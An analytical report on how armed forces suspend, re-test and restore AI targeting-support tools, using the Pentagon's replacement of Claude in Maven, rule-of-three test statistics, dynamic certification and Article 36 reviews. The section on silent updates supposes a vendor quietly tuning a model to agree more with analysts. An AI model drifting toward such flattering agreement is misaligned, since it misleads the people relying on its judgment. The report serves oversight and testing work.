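The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude from Maven is the best recent evidence of how long withdrawal takes. The Pentagon removed it over a contract dispute, not a safety finding. Anthropic wanted to bar its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. No published review had found that Claude nominated wrong targets or misled analysts.

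Officials expected the removal of Claude to be slow. In February 2026, one told Axios that the Pentagon would need "an orderly replacement" if it dropped Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Claude had been the only AI model authorised in classified settings until shortly before then. Around the end of that month, President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out.

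The war with Iran began at almost the same time, and US forces reportedly kept using Claude in it (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026), which the phase-out period permitted. The Marine Corps moved faster. Rozouvan and Barton (2026) report that a colonel ruled out using Claude within the Corps' version of Maven in an interview on 20 March. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

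On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago". He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then the six months had already run out. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 11 October Sankar said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact.

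The whole process therefore took about seven months, and Maven's share of it took less. Scientific American reports that it took this long partly because engineers had to remove each integration piece by piece, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews before it could run on a classified system. The magazine also notes that each model makes different kinds of mistakes. An analyst who has learned to spot Claude's may miss those of its successor, so operators could catch a smaller share of errors for a while even if the new model is more accurate.

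Seven months is probably longer than an emergency suspension would need. The Pentagon had to install a replacement first because it wanted to keep the functions Claude provided. It could have disabled them much sooner if it had been willing to do without them. But this removal also had unusual advantages, including a presidential order and several large companies ready to supply a substitute. Replacing a specialised targeting model with no commercial rival might take far longer.

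In a safety suspension, the force would have to stop the dangerous use on the first day, before looking for a substitute. Operation Epic Fury lasted 38 days, so a faulty tool phased out over six months could have contributed to every strike in it.

The reports of a smooth transition are weak evidence that the new models are reliable. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but user preference and speed don't measure how often the models are wrong. Sankar's claim of no operational impact could mean that the replacements work equally well, or that nobody has compared their errors.

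Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. According to Sankar, people who build applications on the platform now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, that customers can run themselves. This should make it easier to suspend any one model, as long as administrators can block that model for all users at once.

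## Re-testing and return to use

After a force suspends a tool, someone has to find the fault, fix it and confirm that the fix works. The ICRC calls for modification, re-testing and re-review but does not say how much testing is enough. The table sets out the steps for a tool that nominated a flour store as a target because lorries visited it at night.

| Step | What people do |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Run the archived model on the archived data and see whether it nominates the store again |
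| Find its extent | Look for other nominations that relied on lorries at night |
| Make a change | Alter the model, the data, the screen or the checking procedure |
| Test the fix | Try the new version on mills, bakeries and depots that developers have not used |
| Test for new faults | Check that it still finds real rocket stores |
| Test with operators | Have analysts use it at wartime speed on a list with planted errors |
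| Repeat the legal review | Assess the changed tool and its conditions of use |
| Return in stages | Restore the safest use first and review every output |

### From the failure to a fix

If engineers cannot reproduce the failure, the log may be incomplete or the fault may be intermittent. Either way, they don't yet know what to repair. If the system uses a language model, they should repeat the test many times because the model's answers can vary. It might, for example, nominate the flour store in six of 20 runs.

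Engineers can find the extent of the fault by changing one input at a time. If the nomination disappears when they delete the lorry records, they should look for every other nomination that relied on night traffic. If it disappears when they correct an old label, the fault is in the database.

Passing the failed case again is weak evidence of a repair. A tool that fails a case 30% of the time will pass a single re-run 70% of the time even if nobody has changed it. Nine passes in a row are unlikely to be luck, because the unchanged tool would do that only about 4% of the time. But the developers may have corrected only this one case, for example by training the model on pictures of this warehouse.

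Cases that played no part in the repair are better evidence. Suppose engineers collect 100 such mills, bakeries and depots, and the old version nominates 20 of them as targets while the new version nominates two. The fix has clearly helped, but the new version's true error rate on such buildings could still be as high as about 6%.

A tool that nominated nothing would also do well on that test, so engineers have to run the new version on known military sites too. If it used to find 90% of rocket stores and now finds 60%, the repair has made it miss more real ones. Engineers should also test cases that don't involve warehouses, because retraining a model can unintentionally change other answers.

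### Testing with operators

The ICRC recommends that tests cover how people are likely to use a system, including the risk that they rely on it too much. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do so. Surveys can show that analysts felt rushed, but analysts can't report errors they never noticed. To measure those, testers need to plant errors and compare the share that analysts catch before and after the system is repaired.

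Time pressure can also change the software's output. In Kwik's Targeting Adviser case, officers under pressure phrased their questions urgently, and the language model became less accurate. Kwik thinks a stressful simulation might have exposed the fault but could also have missed it. Testers may write differently from officers in combat because they have different personalities or know the exercise is not real. Testing the repaired system on the questions officers typed during operations would partly address this problem.

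### The rule of three

Suppose a tool completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to be the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms then gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

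A tool needs about 300 trials without a failure to support the claim that its failure rate is under 1%, and about 3,000 to support a claim of under 0.1%. If it fails any of them, it needs more trials.

| Failures | 95% upper limit | Trials to support under 1% | Trials to support under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |
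| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Requiring a test with no failures would reject many good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets a 1% standard, but it has only about a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Testers can avoid this by planning a longer test that permits a few failures. They have to choose the length in advance, because testers who keep adding trials until the result looks acceptable will approve too many bad tools.

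Reviewers also have to decide what counts as a failure. If a force accepts that 2% of target nominations will be wrong, it should estimate the overall error rate instead of requiring zero errors, because a tool with a 2% error rate would almost never complete 300 trials without one. A zero-failure test suits rare and grave errors, such as nominating a building that public maps label as a school.

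### Why wartime tests fall short

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers use 300 images that show only 30 buildings, each from ten angles. If the tool gets all the images of a building right or all of them wrong, the test has only 30 independent trials and the upper limit is 10%, not 1%.

The trials must also resemble the cases in which the tool will be used. If a fault appears only in a situation that arises once in 1,000 cases, 300 random trials have a 74% chance of missing it. Testers should therefore separately test conditions they already suspect of causing faults, such as Kwik's clothing pattern seen from many angles. They can't do this for conditions nobody has thought of or deceptions the enemy has not yet tried.

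Testers also need to know the right answer in each trial to recognize failures. If they notice only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean trials support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, rather than 1%.

Simulation can supply more trials, and DOT&E says that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". But DOT&E also wants testers to keep comparing simulations with physical tests. That caution is sensible, because Probasco and colleagues cite research that few tactical or operational models not based on physics have ever been adequately validated, so three thousand simulated trials might mainly show that a tool works in the simulator.

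A large archive of real cases with confirmed answers would help more. Software can run through thousands of cases quickly, but establishing the answers is slow. At two hours per case, 3,000 cases take 6,000 hours, or 30 days for 20 people working ten hours a day. If a force starts this work after a suspension, the war may end before it finishes, so it should build the archive in peacetime and keep adding to it. It should also withhold part of the archive from developers, because a model adjusted to fit the test cases will do better on those than on new ones.

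### Iterative review and dynamic certification

Since no feasible test can rule out every fault, Kwik argues that approval should remain open to revision. Kwik proposes an "iterative review" with four attributes. Its findings are provisional, so reviewers state what they reasonably believe on the available evidence and accept that they may have missed something. The review is longitudinal, which means it continues after the force adopts the system. It is adaptive, so reviewers can change an earlier finding and impose restrictions without undue delay. It is also proactive, so reviewers collect data from operations without waiting for a complaint.

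Reviewers could respond to new evidence by restricting a system's use or by revoking its legal approval, which Kwik considers reasonable in the Targeting Adviser case. The process would require constant monitoring, which could be a heavy burden for poorer states. Kwik suggests that these states could require manufacturers to build monitoring into the product.

The framework comes from civilian robotics. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) proposed that regulators approve a machine for particular uses in particular contexts and keep revising the list, instead of giving it a single pass or fail. They compare this with how American regulators first approve a drug for limited use and widen the approval as evidence accumulates.

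They describe three stages of testing:

- Early-phase testing takes place in a laboratory or on a mathematical model, before or during construction.
- Transitional testing puts the system into real settings under close control. Testers deliberately seek out hard cases to find where it stops working.
- Confirmatory testing allows use within the approved pairs, with close monitoring that testers can gradually reduce.

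Testers can move back a stage when they learn something new. In one example, a delivery drone must land wherever it loses its radio connection, and might hit a delivery robot on the ground. Designers assume that the drone is as likely to lose a connection as to regain one, and calculate that it will complete its mission safely at least about 93% of the time. If tests disprove the assumption, the designers return to the model and calculate again. They might then permit flights only where the chance of losing the connection is no more than 15%. That limit may allow flights in a suburb but not in a city, unless someone installs more signal towers or gives the drone a better radio.

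For a targeting tool, an approved pair could be "nominate vehicles" in "open desert with images less than a day old", which is more useful to a commander than a general statement that the tool is reliable. But the comparison has limits. Engineers can measure how often a radio drops out, but estimating how likely an enemy is to try a new decoy is much harder. The method also depends on people noticing failures during use, and a flour store under a collapsed roof is harder to notice than a drone on top of a robot.

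### Whether Article 36 requires another review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers decision-support systems. The ICRC holds that it covers systems that are part of the process for using a weapon, because software that influences how a force uses its weapons is part of its method of warfare. On this view, a tool that nominates buildings for air strikes needs a review.

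The opposing argument is that such a tool only informs people. States do not review maps or intelligence reports as weapons, although commanders use both to choose targets. The dispute is therefore about how much a tool must shape an attack before it becomes part of a method of warfare. A program that ranks a thousand targets and matches each with a missile is much closer to one than a map is. Software that only translates captured documents is probably outside the rule. For the wider range of decision-support systems, the ICRC itself asks states only to consider reviews, at least as policy or good practice.

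There is also disagreement about when reviews are required. The treaty requires one during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of something new. The ICRC also wants updated reviews after new uses and significant modifications. A substantial change arguably makes a tool new again, so the rule would cover most repaired tools. Kwik, who favours continuing reviews, concedes that a duty to review an unchanged system after adoption is hard to find in the treaty's wording and harder still in customary law.

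Some lawyers may also object to provisional approval, since the treaty requires states to determine whether use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Kwik replies that many take this to mean normal expected use, judged at the time of the review. This interpretation seems right, because otherwise states could hardly approve any complex weapon.

It is sensible to repeat the review after a suspension, whether or not the treaty requires it. The first review was based on an assumption about how the tool worked, and the failure has disproved it. Reviewers can also attach conditions, such as a maximum age for images, that commanders include in the rules of engagement.

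### Updates and silent changes

Developers may change a model every few weeks, so a force can't repeat every test each time. The ICRC limits re-testing to modifications that alter a system's function or effects, but developers often can't tell whether an update does this until they test it. Every update therefore needs at least a short test, and some need much more extensive testing.

| Change | Minimum test |
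|---|---|
| A security patch that leaves the model and data alone | Archived cases, to confirm that the answers are the same |
| New wording or placement of a warning | An exercise with operators |
| A lower score for flagging a target | Precision and recall at the new score |
| A new source of data | Accuracy of the source, then cases that rely on it |
| A retrained or replaced model | The full set of tests, including one with operators |
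| The same software in a new place or for a new task | Fresh cases from that place or task |

An unannounced change by the vendor is more dangerous. After a force approves a language model that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can adjust the model without changing its name. The screen looks the same and the approval is still on file, but that approval is based on tests of a different model. If the adjustment made the model more likely to agree with users, it may now more readily support an analyst who already suspects a warehouse.

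The force could require the vendor to keep each approved version fixed and to announce every change. It should also rerun archived cases at regular intervals to check for unannounced changes. By the rule of three, if an update alters 1% of answers, about 300 cases give a 95% chance of including at least one that changes. Testers must first measure how much the answers normally vary between runs, or they will mistake ordinary variation for an update.

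Frequent updates also prevent evidence from accumulating. If reviewers can confirm 100 cases a month and the vendor replaces the model every month, even a perfect record can support only the claim that each version's failure rate is under 3%. Reviewers could justify combining results from different months only if the versions behaved alike. A force may therefore do better to keep an older model for six months than to install every improvement, provided the older model still receives security patches.

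### The Pentagon's capacity to re-test

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he described some of its functions as redundant and said they affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. One of the two units it lost outright had handled emerging technologies.

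The office has since recovered a little, to 45 civilian posts by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some finished testing and the Pentagon cancelled others. Still, there are now almost four programmes per civilian post, up from about two before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise.

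The Pentagon also cut outside support, ending all the office's work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. GAO found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months, and asked whether the Pentagon needs its own repository rather than one that a contractor manages. Engineers re-running old cases after a suspension would need that access within hours.

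The evidence so far shows a greater risk, but Military Times notes that GAO did not confirm any case in which a system had reached troops with an undetected problem. Each military service also has its own testers, who may be able to re-test a targeting tool even though the central office is small. But the central office is independent of the services that want the equipment, which matters most when a command is pressing for a tool's return.

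Other oversight is also limited. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. In another report, GAO recommended repeated testing with continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed with seven of that report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

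Outsiders can also see less about testing. In August 2026 the Pentagon restricted the test office's annual reports to people with a departmental access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to compile American weaknesses from them. Officials removed the links to the reports, but the watchdog group POGO found that the files were still reachable on 17 August and published copies. The official's concern is reasonable for details of current weaknesses, but withholding whole reports also hides whether anyone tested a system at all.

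### The argument that re-testing is too slow

Military Times reports that Hegseth defended faster procurement in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." For a suspended tool, the same argument is that delaying its return also harms people. Operation Epic Fury lasted 38 days, and preparing a test of 3,000 cases from scratch could take 30 days. By then the enemy may have changed its tactics, making the results out of date, and troops would have gone without a tool that might have found the launchers firing at them.

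The point about delay is strong when a force is defending itself. The point about changing tactics is weaker, because it applies equally to the tool's original approval. If test results go out of date within weeks, the force has less reason to trust the results behind that approval, so it has more reason to keep testing.

A force can restore a suspended system's uses one at a time. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024), a paper on dynamic certification, proposes this kind of approach, with a system's autonomy and scope increasing gradually as evidence accumulates. The ICRC likewise recommends that armed forces limit decision-support systems to tasks and contexts for which they have specifically tested and reviewed them.

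After the flour-store strike, a force could restore the supply-planning function almost immediately if it did not share the fault. The force could then let the tool suggest where to send a drone, since a false suggestion would waste only drone time as long as nobody treated the location as a target. Next, it might let the tool nominate launchers that analysts have just seen firing, and then isolated buildings with recent images.

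Before each targeting use is restored, reviewers could run the tool on live data and hide its results from analysts until they had made their own decisions. This would test the tool against the current enemy without exposing anyone to its errors. If planners working by hand prepared 70 targets a day, reviewers would have 300 comparisons in under five days. Finding out whether the tool or the analysts were right would take longer, and the test can't measure how analysts behave when they see the tool's recommendations before deciding.

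If the force restores each use separately, it can employ the functions that have passed while it tests the others, but this does not reduce the total amount of testing. Showing that four uses each fail less than 1% of the time takes about 1,200 trials without a failure, or 300 per use, because success with launchers in a desert is little evidence that the system will work on apartment blocks. The force should restore the nomination of buildings in a crowded city last, and a short war may end before it does.
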